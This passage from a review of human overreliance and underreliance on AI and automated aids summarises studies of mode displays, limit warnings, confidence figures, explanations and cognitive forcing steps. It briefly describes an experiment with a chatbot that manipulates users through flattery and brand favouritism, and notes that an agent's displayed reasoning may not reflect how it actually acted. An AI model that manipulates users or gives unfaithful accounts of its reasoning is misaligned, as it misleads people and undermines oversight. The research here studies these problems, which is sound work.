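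The third study tested whether correcting people's self-confidence changed how they used AI advice. The correction made them reject good advice less often and improved their performance, but it did not reduce overreliance. Misplaced self-confidence therefore looks more like a cause of underreliance than of overreliance. This may be because many participants started out overconfident, and lowering their confidence would make them defer to the AI more, whether or not its advice was right.

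### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much an aid's opinion adds to their own. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that makes disease three times as likely as no disease, a probability of 75 percent. If the aid then flags the same shadow for the same reason, it adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 75 percent. A radiologist who treats the aid's opinion as independent multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 by 3 and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. This mistake is called correlation neglect. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), the researcher Amine Bennouna compares it to an echo chamber.

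Bennouna and his co-authors give a mathematical account of the problem. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a person who makes a yes-or-no decision by combining two pieces of evidence:

combined evidence = w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the person's evidence and the aid's, measured in log odds, and the two w's are the weights the person gives them. A positive total means "yes". The overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's evidence that the person already has. An ideal decision-maker adjusts the weights for the overlap, while someone with complete correlation neglect uses the same weights regardless of overlap.

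If the person and the aid agree, counting evidence twice cannot change a yes-or-no decision. It only makes the person more confident, which matters if they would otherwise have ordered another test. Wrong decisions arise when the two disagree and the person gives the aid too much weight.

If a person already has 90 percent of the aid's evidence, and ignores this overlap but otherwise trusts the aid fully, the aid makes them less accurate unless its evidence is at least 80 percent as informative as their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier theoretical paper, concludes that a weak aid is better withheld in this situation. The loss can be small, however. If the aid's evidence is 40 percent as informative as the person's own, an ideal decision-maker would give it about a sixth of the weight. According to the model, a person who is right 76 percent of the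 time alone would still be right about 75 percent of the time if they weighted the two equally.

Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller language model. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. The main problem was underreliance, as the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70 percent of the time. A simulated rule that combined their stated confidence with the AI's record on each question followed GPT-4o 92 percent of the time, and was right 2.6 percentage points more often than the workers were.

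The experiment had almost no chance of showing harm from double counting. At the workers' level of trust, the model predicts harm to someone who ignores the overlap completely only if they already have more than about 86 percent of the AI's evidence. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. The data also ruled out complete neglect, and double counting does less damage when people are partly aware of the overlap. A better test would use a task such as reading X-rays, where the person and the AI use the same image.

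The results for Llama also bear on the second premise. With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the AI's accuracy on each question, whereas the workers could read the answer and judge the reasoning. They apparently combined their general beliefs about the AI with evidence from its advice.

Correlation neglect is more a form of divergence than a competing explanation. A person who does not realise that the aid uses the same evidence as they do has a wrong model of the aid, though the error is about its sources rather than its accuracy.

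### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts differ in where they place the errors and in what payment alone should do.

| Account | Where people should accept wrong advice | Effect of paying for accuracy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of the aid | Where they expect it to be right | Small, unless they can check the answer | Bansal and colleagues: error boundaries that are easier to learn improve people's models and affect performance |
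| Checking costs too much | Where checks are slow or mistakes are cheap | Large | Marcoccia and colleagues: accuracy improved but stayed well below the level without AI |
| Attention lapses | Where they are busy or distracted, even if they know the aid is weak | Moderate, since people can look and still not see | Manzey and colleagues: earlier studies found that most people who erred had not checked fully |
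| Low self-confidence | Where they were right but unsure | Small | Ma and colleagues: correcting self-confidence did not reduce overreliance |
| Lower threshold for answering | On questions they would otherwise decline | More refusals to answer | Marcoccia and colleagues: refusals rose slightly, and confidence rose sharply with AI |
| Overlooked overlap | Where the aid disagrees but adds little new evidence | Small | Kong and colleagues: too little overlap for a real test |

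Each of these experiments measured only part of what is needed. A stronger design would adapt Sheridan's method of asking people to predict success. Before each recommendation, participants would state whether they expect the aid to be right, and the software would record which evidence they open. Suppose someone follows 20 wrong recommendations, having expected the aid to be right in 12 cases and wrong in eight. A wrong mental model could explain the 12 but not the eight, and the record would show whether the person had checked the evidence in those eight.

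The researchers would then teach half the participants where the aid fails. If a wrong model caused the 12 errors, most of them should disappear. Paying participants for accuracy should mainly affect the errors they could have caught by checking. Some participants would have to do the task without being asked for predictions, because asking would probably make people think more about the aid's weaknesses.

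### Which errors a better model would prevent

The fourth premise is false as stated. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study had all the knowledge they needed and still followed the aid, and the people writing cover letters knew their aid's suggestions contained mistakes. A weaker form of the divergence account still holds, partly because some of the other causes work through people's beliefs. For example, how often people think an aid fails affects whether checking it seems worth the effort.

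A wrong mental model probably explains more overreliance in tasks where people cannot judge the answer in the time they have than in other tasks. Marvin's players and the people answering film questions were in this position, as is an operator who receives unfamiliar advice about a cooling plant. They have to rely mainly on their model of the aid, so an error in it easily leads them to accept bad advice. Experimental evidence supports this for Marvin's players, but for the film questions it is an inference from the confidence ratings.

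A wrong mental model explains less of people's overreliance when they have access to evidence that the aid is wrong, as with a spelling mistake or a reading in the space capsule. The model can affect whether they check, but finding the error also depends on how much time, effort and attention they can give to checking. Telling them more about how the aid works may not help, and it could make matters worse if Rismani and colleagues' result holds up.

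If an aid's errors have no pattern and the aid is usually better than the person, giving the person a more accurate mental model of it prevents almost no errors. Reducing errors then requires improving the aid or giving the person new evidence to check it against.

When the aid's errors follow a pattern, knowing the pattern also reduces the work of checking. If 30 of 100 scans are blurred and the aid fails mainly on those, a radiologist who knows this can concentrate on 30 scans instead of 100.

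## Displays that show the aid's state, confidence and reasons

A radiologist might learn in training that an aid fails on blurred scans, but a display could also remind her at the right moment, by marking a scan as blurred or showing that the aid's confidence is low. To do this, designers have tried displays that show the system's mode, how close the system is to its limits, the state of the process, the aid's confidence or the reasons for its advice.

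### Fewer modes or a clearer mode display

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when needed to keep a gap behind the car in front. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) uses it to compare two remedies for mode confusion, showing more modes on the display and changing the machine so that it has fewer modes.

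Like Rushby, they started by describing the system as a state machine. The usual system has six states:

- off
- armed: switched on, but waiting for the driver to set a speed
- cancelled: the driver has braked, and the system remembers the speed
- override: the driver is pressing the accelerator
- speed control: the system holds the set speed on a clear road
- gap control: the system follows the car in front

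Displays usually group some of these states into one mode. Eom and Lee require that the same action in the same displayed mode always lead to the same next mode. An international standard for these systems uses three modes: off, standby and active. When Eom and Lee grouped the armed, cancelled and override states under standby, the design failed this requirement, because pressing "resume" restarts automatic control if the system is cancelled but does nothing if it is armed. The display looks the same in both cases, so a driver could press the button, believe that the car was keeping its distance, and fail to brake when another car cut in.

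Their first repair split standby into its three states, which gave a display with five modes. In their second repair, they changed the car itself. They removed the armed state, so that switching the system on starts speed control at once, and made the accelerator cancel automatic control as the brake does. This left three modes: off, cancelled and active. The second repair would also have prevented Degani's surprise on the exit ramp, because his cruise control would have been cancelled when he first accelerated.

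Forty drivers with little experience of cruise control tried both designs, and a common four-mode display, in a simulator that steered for them. Each drive had ten events, such as a car cutting in or a red light. After each event the experimenter covered the display, paused the simulation and asked which mode the system was in. The experimenter then uncovered the display and asked again. Each figure below is based on 400 answers.

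| Design | Wrong with display covered | Wrong after looking | Wrongly thought the system was active (covered / after looking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five modes | 16.5% | 10% | 20 / 4 answers |
| Four modes | 16.5% | 8% | 12 / 1 answers |
| Three modes | 4.5% | 1% | 13 / 4 answers |

The three-mode design produced far fewer errors, and all 40 drivers liked it best. The five-mode display did no better than the four-mode one, although it had passed the formal test and the four-mode display had not. Looking at the five-mode display made drivers more likely to mistake armed for cancelled, raising the error rate from 11 percent with the display covered to 26 percent. Eom and Lee attributed this partly to the similar colours of the two labels, orange and red.

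The last column, taken from their detailed tables, makes the result less impressive. The most dangerous mistake is probably to think the car is controlling its speed when it is not, and drivers made this mistake about as often with three modes as with four. Most of the improvement came from no longer having to tell armed, cancelled and override apart. This is a real gain, because those states respond differently to the driver, but drivers still forgot to turn the simpler system back on.

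The simpler design also removes a convenience that drivers may want, because a driver who accelerates briefly to overtake now has to press "resume" afterwards. Boeing's HOLD mode offered pilots a similar convenience.

### Warnings before the system reaches a limit

A mode display shows what a system is doing now, but a driver may also need to know that it is about to stop. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested such warnings in a simulated car. The car steered and controlled its speed while the driver monitored it. Its automatic steering switched off in very sharp bends and where the road markings had worn away. In dense fog, both the automatic steering and the speed control switched off.

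A car can predict some of these failures from its speed and a map of the road. In one design, a yellow cloud appeared on the instrument panel as the car approached a limit, then a larger red one, with the cause and an instruction such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". One sound meant that the driver had to take over the steering, and another meant that the driver had to take over both steering and speed. The steering wheel stiffened while the automation was on and jerked three times when it stopped. In effect, the display showed the driver part of the system's error boundary shortly before the car crossed it.

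Forty drivers used either this display or a basic one that showed only the current mode, in three sessions over three weeks. Both groups had first read a tutorial about the system's limits. The warnings helped in some situations but not others:

- Driving: after the automation stopped in fog, drivers with warnings stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane on average, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in bends, on worn markings or in traffic jams.
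- Knowledge: drivers with warnings scored significantly better on two of 12 questions about the system. One asked whether it could handle any bend (6.2 against 4.3 out of 10), and the other whether it could brake to match a car travelling at any speed (3.8 against 2.0).
- Attention: they looked at the instrument panel more before sharp bends and worn markings, but not before fog or traffic jams.
- Workload: they rated it higher, at 21.6 against 16.2 out of 60.

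Two results out of 12, each with a p-value of about 0.03, are weak evidence of better knowledge, and a score of 3.8 still leans towards the wrong answer. Drivers' knowledge also did not match their driving. The group with warnings drove better in fog without knowing more about the system's behaviour there, but drove no better in bends, where they did know more. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers could react to the cloud's size and colour using peripheral vision, while the text taught them about limits but took their attention. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

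Trust rose more over the sessions among drivers who received warnings, even though the display kept reminding them that the automation could fail. This may be appropriate, because a system that warns of its failures is safer to use than one that does not. But drivers may start to wait for a warning instead of watching the road. This is dangerous because engineers can program warnings only for limits they know about, and nobody has a complete list of the cases in which a learned model fails.

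### Showing the process instead of a recommendation

A display can also improve the operator's model of the process. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) proposed that designers stop trying to plan a response to every emergency and instead give operators the designers' own understanding of the plant. They warned that advice prepared beforehand risks "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events". A designer cannot foresee every combination of faults and maintenance work, so the operator has to finish the design on the spot.

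They describe a plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its pipes. Applied to a data centre's cooling plant, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Temperature limits for the computers, and the energy budget |
| Balances | Heat produced by the computers against heat removed |
| General functions | How well each cooling circuit transfers heat |
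| Equipment | The flow that each pump should give at its current speed |
| Physical layout | Where the pumps and valves are and how they connect |

Each level in the table gives the reason for the level below it and shows how the plant achieves what the level above requires. An operator can read the higher levels to find out why a pump is running, or the lower levels to find out how to remove more heat.

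The computer in this scheme checks the sensors against one another, calculates the balances and compares them with normal values. If one circuit removes less heat than its flow and temperatures imply, the display shows the discrepancy at that circuit but doesn't recommend a repair. The operator may know that a technician worked on one of the circuit's valves that morning, information the computer doesn't have. Because the display describes the problem in the same terms as the operator, the operator can use this knowledge to interpret the discrepancy instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

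Rasmussen and Goodstein also wanted to show operators the reasons behind the design. Someone who is thinking of overriding a safety lock during an emergency needs to know what it protects against. Manuals explain how equipment works but seldom why the designers chose it, and the person who knew may have changed jobs. The main drawback is that operators have to find and interpret the right display, which takes longer than reading a recommendation.

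Their paper reports no experiment. In 1992 Rasmussen and Kim Vicente introduced ecological interface design, which also makes the limits and relationships in a process directly visible. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) reviews several experiments in which such displays helped people diagnose faults in simulated plants. In one, by Burns, people detected a fault soonest with the display that kept related data furthest apart, but diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the one that combined the data most fully. In most of these experiments, people controlled the process by hand, so those experiments did not show whether the displays help someone judge a computer's advice.

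### An experiment with faulty advice

Borst and colleagues tested this in a simulated air traffic control task. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who already knew the display, but none was a professional controller. A computer recommended heading or speed changes to keep aircraft apart or send them towards their exit points. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation. If they did neither, the computer would carry it out.

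When participants selected an aircraft, they saw a circle containing every heading and speed it could fly. Each nearby aircraft blocked out a triangle of combinations that would bring the two aircraft too close together. Every other point in the circle was safe, so participants could see whether the computer's recommendation was acceptable and what the alternatives were.

In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The triangles were based on these broadcasts, while the radar screen showed the true position. Three of the four recommendations in each of these runs were wrong, and part of the space that appeared safe was dangerous. A participant could discover the fault by noticing that a triangle did not line up with its aircraft on the radar.

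For half the participants, clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that had caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. Everyone had the circle and triangles, so the experiment tested only the benefit of these links.

In complex traffic, significantly more participants with links than without found the faulty aircraft and correctly explained what was wrong (p = 0.046). But those with links did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and both groups accepted a lot of it.

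The second result is hard to interpret because accepting advice did not always mean relying on it. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received a recommendation. Many quickly clicked a button to clear the recommendation and then flew the aircraft as they liked. The "accept" button was above "reject", which may have made it more convenient. Only six of the 16 participants worked through the advice as the researchers had intended. An overreliance rate based on the buttons would therefore count some people who had never meant to follow the advice.

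In simple traffic with a fault, however, participants who had the links took longer to respond and inspected more aircraft. Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in displays that show every workable action, because they help people judge a recommendation but also make them more likely to prefer something else. This preference is harmless if their alternative is equally good, but becomes underreliance if the computer has found a better solution than they can.

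Designers of language-model tools face a similar choice. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends applying ecological interface design to these tools, for instance by showing users which sources the system considers and when. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conversational assistant with a dashboard for industrial tasks but does not predict which one people would rely on more. The assistant takes less effort to use but may hide the evidence for its answers, while the dashboard lets users trace how the data led to a decision.

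### When a confidence figure helps

An aid can also display the probability that each recommendation is right. Suppose it accurately gives 50 recommendations a probability of 90 percent and another 50 a probability of 60 percent. It is then right in 45 + 30 = 75 cases. A person who is right 70 percent of the time alone can follow the aid on the first 50 and decide the rest unaided, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions. Without the probabilities, this person could not tell the two groups apart and would do best to follow every recommendation.

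This benefit depends on two conditions, as the same 100 cases show.

| Situation | Correct if the person always follows the aid | Correct if the person follows it only at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Figures accurate, person right on 70% of both groups | 75 | 80 |
| Figures reversed, so that "90%" means 60% and "60%" means 90% | 75 | 65 |
| Figures accurate, person right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second | 75 | 70 |

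In the second row, the aid's confidence is badly calibrated, and a person who acts on it does worse than one who ignores it. In the third row, the confidence figures are accurate and the person is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but finds the same cases hard as the aid does. Someone without independent knowledge of the doubtful cases gains nothing from deciding them alone. The confidence figure could still be useful if it led them to order another test or ask a colleague.

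Stated confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones to be useful, and good calibration does not guarantee this. An aid that states "75%" for all 100 recommendations and is right on 75 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its figures do not show which recommendations to check.

Language models often express doubt in words instead of numbers. This brings back the problem that Sheridan could not solve, because "probably" may mean 60 percent to one reader and 90 percent to another. A language model also generates its expressions of doubt as part of its text, so a developer has to test whether answers containing "I'm not certain" are wrong more often than other answers before anyone can treat the model's tone as evidence of accuracy.

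### Six kinds of support compared

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared confidence figures with five other kinds of support. In the study, 108 people answered 20 questions about choosing meals to manage diabetes. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of the six kinds of support. Eighteen participants received each kind.

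The second-stage answers show the effect of the suggestion alone. The AI was right in 1,674 of 2,160 cases, or 77.5 percent. Participants had initially answered correctly in 203 of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they abandoned the right answer in 94 of these (46 percent). They had initially answered incorrectly in 481 of the cases where the AI was right, and they stayed wrong in 281 of these (58 percent). Chen and colleagues emphasise overreliance, but their figures show at least as much underreliance. Participants' accuracy rose only from 65 to 68 percent, about 10 points below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

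Participants also tended to get the same questions wrong as the AI. Working alone, they were right in 71 percent of the cases where the AI was right but in only 42 percent of those where it was wrong, so they often lacked the knowledge to correct it.

The third stage gave these results for accuracy:

| Support | What participants saw or did | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | The AI's confidence and an estimate of their own performance | Significant rise (p = 0.004) |
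| Explanations in text or pictures | The AI's reasoning, or labels on the parts of the image it used | Significant rise for one kind (p = 0.018), not for the other (p = 0.673) |
| Performance chart | The AI's record so far beside their own | Not significant (p = 0.092) |
| Questions | Questions from the AI about its suggestion | Not significant (p = 0.302) |
| Human feedback | They stated their own confidence and guessed the AI's | Not significant (p = 0.674) |

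The paper is inconsistent about which kind of explanation worked. It was the text according to the abstract and conclusion, but the pictures according to one passage in the results. According to another passage, the questions significantly improved people's ability to follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones, but according to a later one, this ability declined.

The result for confidence levels is the most consistent. Chen and colleagues report that people who saw the AI's confidence levels followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so the levels appear to have reduced both underreliance and overreliance. Participants' trust ratings did not change significantly.

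This is still modest evidence for confidence displays. The group also saw an estimate of their own performance, which may have helped as much as the AI's figure. No group answered a third time without new support, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think. A significant result in one group of 18 but not in another also does not show that the first kind of support is better, since that requires a direct comparison between the groups. One participant wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level." That doubt was sensible, because users cannot tell from a confidence figure alone whether it is calibrated.

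### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

An explanation is supposed to narrow the gap between the operator's mental model and the computer model by showing why the aid reached its answer. But a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing, as well as a right one. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people continued to overrely on AI when given explanations.

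An explanation can look successful even if it only persuades people to follow the aid. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people who decide alone are right half the time. They follow right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, which is 60 percent without explanations and 80 percent with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 48 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
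| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 74 |

Accuracy rises by six points and underreliance falls, but people are no better at spotting a wrong recommendation. Researchers who measured only accuracy would recommend the explanations. If the aid's errors were dangerous, the four extra wrong recommendations that people followed could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

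An explanation can reduce overreliance only if people can check it against their own evidence with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In the diabetes study, a participant who received questions from the AI noticed that it kept referring to pizza on a plate that clearly had none. Anyone could see that error, whereas an ordinary person would find it hard to verify a claim such as "This meal is better for your blood sugar." The links in the air traffic display worked similarly, because participants could compare each triangle with an aircraft on the radar.

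A conclusion can be right even when the reason given for it is false. Another participant saw the AI make the same kind of mistake about pizza and wanted to choose the other plate instead, but the recommended meal might still have been the better one. Someone who rejects advice whenever its explanation has a flaw will replace some overreliance with underreliance.

A good explanation also has to reflect how the system reached its answer. Feng and colleagues warned that the reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its action. Someone can check each step of such an explanation, find nothing wrong and still learn little about when the system fails. Explanations also take time to read, and they can make a system seem more complex. In the diabetes study, participants who received text explanations rated the system as more complex afterwards (p = 0.008).

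### Comparing the designs

The diabetes and air traffic studies recorded how people responded to both right and wrong advice. The two driving studies measured whether people knew the mode or controlled the car well. These measures are relevant to supervision but do not show whether people would accept wrong advice.

| Design | Gap addressed | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Cost |
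|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer modes (Eom and Lee) | Belief about the current mode | Not measured; mode errors were 3% overall, against 12–13% with more modes | Not measured | Drivers lose automatic resumption after accelerating |
| Warnings of limits (Monsaingeon and colleagues) | Model of the aid: where it fails | Not measured; better driving in fog only | Not measured; trust rose | Higher workload, and no warning of unknown limits |
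| Links in a process display (Borst and colleagues) | Mental model and process | No significant change, despite better diagnosis in complex traffic | No significant change in accepting right advice | Training and more time spent inspecting |
| Confidence levels (Chen and colleagues) | Model of the aid: when it is wrong | Apparently reduced | Apparently reduced | Little effort for the user, but the developer must test calibration |
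| Explanations (Chen and colleagues) | Mental model and computer model | No significant change | No significant change | Reading time; text made the system seem more complex |
| Performance chart (Chen and colleagues) | Model of the aid: its average accuracy | No significant change | No significant change | Does not show which recommendation is wrong |

Confidence levels look best in this table, but they would probably not have helped the air traffic participants. The computer's data contained a false position that looked like any other, so a program calculating its confidence from those data could have reported high confidence in a dangerous recommendation. The radar exposed the error because it measured the aircraft's position independently. Designers who expect such faults therefore have to give operators a second source of evidence that is easy to compare with the first.

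## Designs and training that make people judge for themselves

A second source of evidence helps only if the operator looks at it before accepting the advice. Some designers therefore add a step that makes people think about the case first, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis serves the same purpose. Such a step can slow down acceptance, but it doesn't show operators where the aid goes wrong, which they can learn from training that covers the right cases.

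### Answering first, asking for advice, or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They tested three versions:

- Answer first: the person decides alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer.
- Advice on request: the advice stays hidden until the person clicks a button.
- Delayed advice: the screen says that the AI is processing the image, and the advice appears after 30 seconds.

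People who see advice first tend to stay close to it, so answering first gives them a starting point of their own. Showing advice only when people press a button avoids the resistance that unrequested advice can provoke. If the advice is delayed, people may form a guess that they can then compare with it.

The 199 online workers in the study looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI was right about 75 percent of the meals. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its advice and an explanation immediately. The results for finding the main source of carbohydrate were as follows:

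| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, which was not a significant drop. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another either.

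Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that correct choices fell from about 72 to 67 percent where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions. It treats a forcing step as a change in the effort required, because people have to make that effort whether or not the advice warrants it.

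Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the group averages show a milder effect. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not report significantly less trust in them or willingness to use them. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a system less did better when its advice was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, or that people who noticed the AI's errors liked it less.

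Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Overreliance fell from 77 to 57 percent in the half who enjoy it more and from 50 to 37 percent in the other half, where the change was not significant. Only the first half made significantly better overall decisions when the AI was wrong. The researchers worry that cognitive forcing widens the gap between the two groups. But both groups improved about equally at finding the carbohydrate source, from 8 to 29 percent correct and from 9 to 26 percent.

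None of the three versions told participants that the AI tended to overlook an ingredient. Participants might have worked this out from the list of ingredients the AI had recognised, but the experiment did not test whether they had. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related objection that the explanations in such designs still concern only the machine's choice. Someone considering a different answer gets little help in assessing it.

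Answering first may also make people harder to correct. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their first judgement. A person whose first answer is badly wrong may therefore be the least willing to change it.

### Later tests with text, plans and conversations

Forcing has worked less well in tasks more complicated than choosing an ingredient from a list. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about staff benefits and travel rules, using a reference document and a draft written by a language model. Half the drafts contained hallucinations, plausible statements that the document did not support. One group had to write an answer before seeing the draft, another had to read the document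 first, and a third saw the passages most similar to the draft highlighted. Each person had the forcing step on half of their eight tasks.

The steps did not significantly reduce the harm done by hallucinations. There was little overreliance to reduce, since participants used the model's text in 92 percent of tasks with a sound draft but only 13 percent of tasks with a hallucinated one. Answer quality still fell from 5.8 with sound drafts to 4.3 with hallucinated ones, on a scale based on six questions. Part of this drop may have come from differences between the tasks, because the two kinds of draft answered different questions.

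Some participants also gave a correct answer and a wrong one together in their written replies, which they could not have done by choosing one answer from a list. One reply told a customer that he could use the company credit card for a private hotel stay, then told him to book with his own card. Another participant, in the group that answered before seeing the model's advice, first wrote that they did not have the information, then replaced this with the model's false claim.

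In tasks where they did not have to answer first, people in the answer-first group used the model's text 61 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the highlighting group in tasks without highlights. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that the extra work in some tasks made people look for shortcuts in others. The evidence is weak (p = 0.09), but the effect would matter to anyone who plans to use forcing in only some cases.

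In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied the plans that AI systems often show before or alongside their work. They asked 214 people to review a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

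Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions exercise and highest with the what-if exercise, and only the difference between those two was significant (p = 0.008). Neither exercise differed significantly from having none, although the abstract presents the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance. Participants nevertheless found the what-if exercise more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, people who did the assumptions exercise had about half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with people who did no exercise. But the same analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw figures show they did worse. Swapped codes for right and wrong answers would explain both reversals. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment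 is poor evidence that forcing helps people review plans.

Another variant gives people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

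*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. In its preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring one brand. Without a warning, they followed its recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. A warning beside the suspect message reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the reduction was no longer detectable.

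Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit of writing a reply. The warning that worked also gave people information about the particular message, which a delay does not. Because every decision followed a manipulative message, the experiment can't show whether the warnings would also make people reject good advice.

Reflection can help in some settings. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people more accurate at predicting diabetes. Because the explanations gave people material to reflect on, the study does not show what reflection achieves alone.

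### When the aid has already done part of the work

Forcing steps require a recommendation for people to judge. An aid that does part of a task also leaves things out, and people have to notice the omissions without a prompt.

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied this with 18 clinicians, all medical school graduates or third- or fourth-year medical students. They had to mark every medical concept, such as a disease or a drug, in a set of hospital notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a vocabulary. In one stage, most of them received notes in which a computer had already marked 76 percent of the concepts. They could accept, change or delete each mark and add their own.

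The clinicians were fairly good at catching wrong labels. When the computer had marked the right words but given them the wrong meaning, the median clinician accepted the label unchanged 17 percent of the time. But many clinicians missed certain errors, and ten accepted "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough. Flags showing whether the computer was confident made no noticeable difference.

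Clinicians with pre-marked notes were worse at adding the concepts the computer had left out. They found a median of 58 percent of them, compared with 74 percent for clinicians who started from unmarked notes. In a note with 100 concepts, of which the computer had marked 76, this would mean finding about 14 of the other 24 instead of about 18.

Only three clinicians worked without the marks, so the comparison with each person's own earlier performance is more convincing. On concepts of this kind, clinicians who received marks did 12 percent worse on average than in an earlier stage without them, while the others did 4 percent better. The clinicians did not notice the change. One whose score fell from 63 to 37 percent wrote that they had double-checked for parts that were not marked.

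Omissions are harder to catch than wrong labels. A clinician can compare a wrong label with the phrase it marks, but a missed concept looks like the ordinary text around it. To find it, the clinician has to read the whole note as if the computer had marked nothing, which is the work the marks were meant to save. Readers of breast X-rays face the same difficulty when the software leaves a cancer unmarked. An overreliance rate based on wrong recommendations would not include these errors, because there was no recommendation to follow.

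Clinicians who had the marks still found slightly more concepts overall, because people working from a blank note also overlook easy ones. The losses matter more if the notes will be used to train the next version of the software, since concepts that both the software and the clinician missed would train it to leave such concepts unmarked. Levy and colleagues suggest hiding the marks during a first pass and having a second person add any missing ones afterwards. This applies the answer-first method to searching, but they did not test it.

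### Showing people where an aid fails

Training can correct a person's mental model of the aid before they depend on it. In the life-support experiments described by Manzey and colleagues, people who had seen the aid fail were more likely to check its later diagnoses. But seeing the aid fail may only make people more cautious in general, whereas people who know the conditions under which it fails can tell which cases to check.

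The first stage of the clinical study shows how precisely people can learn such a boundary. The clinicians marked the phrases themselves, and for most phrases the computer then offered ten possible labels. Everyone began with a tutorial of eight short extracts and saw the correct answers after each one, partly to learn how accurate the computer was.

For seven clinicians, the researchers also removed the correct label from the list in a quarter of the less obvious cases. The table shows how often these seven searched the vocabulary for a better label.

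| Computer's list | Searched further |
|---|---|
| Contained a correct label | 17% |
| Lacked one because the phrase was hard for the computer | 82% |
| Lacked one because the researchers had removed it | 73% |

The clinicians had learned which phrases the computer usually got wrong. When it failed on a phrase it should have handled, they searched less and sometimes settled for a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. They got 53 percent of these phrases right, while clinicians with the full list and those with no list both averaged 76 percent. The tutorial had included such failures in about the same proportion, so a few examples were not enough to prepare people for errors with no obvious pattern.

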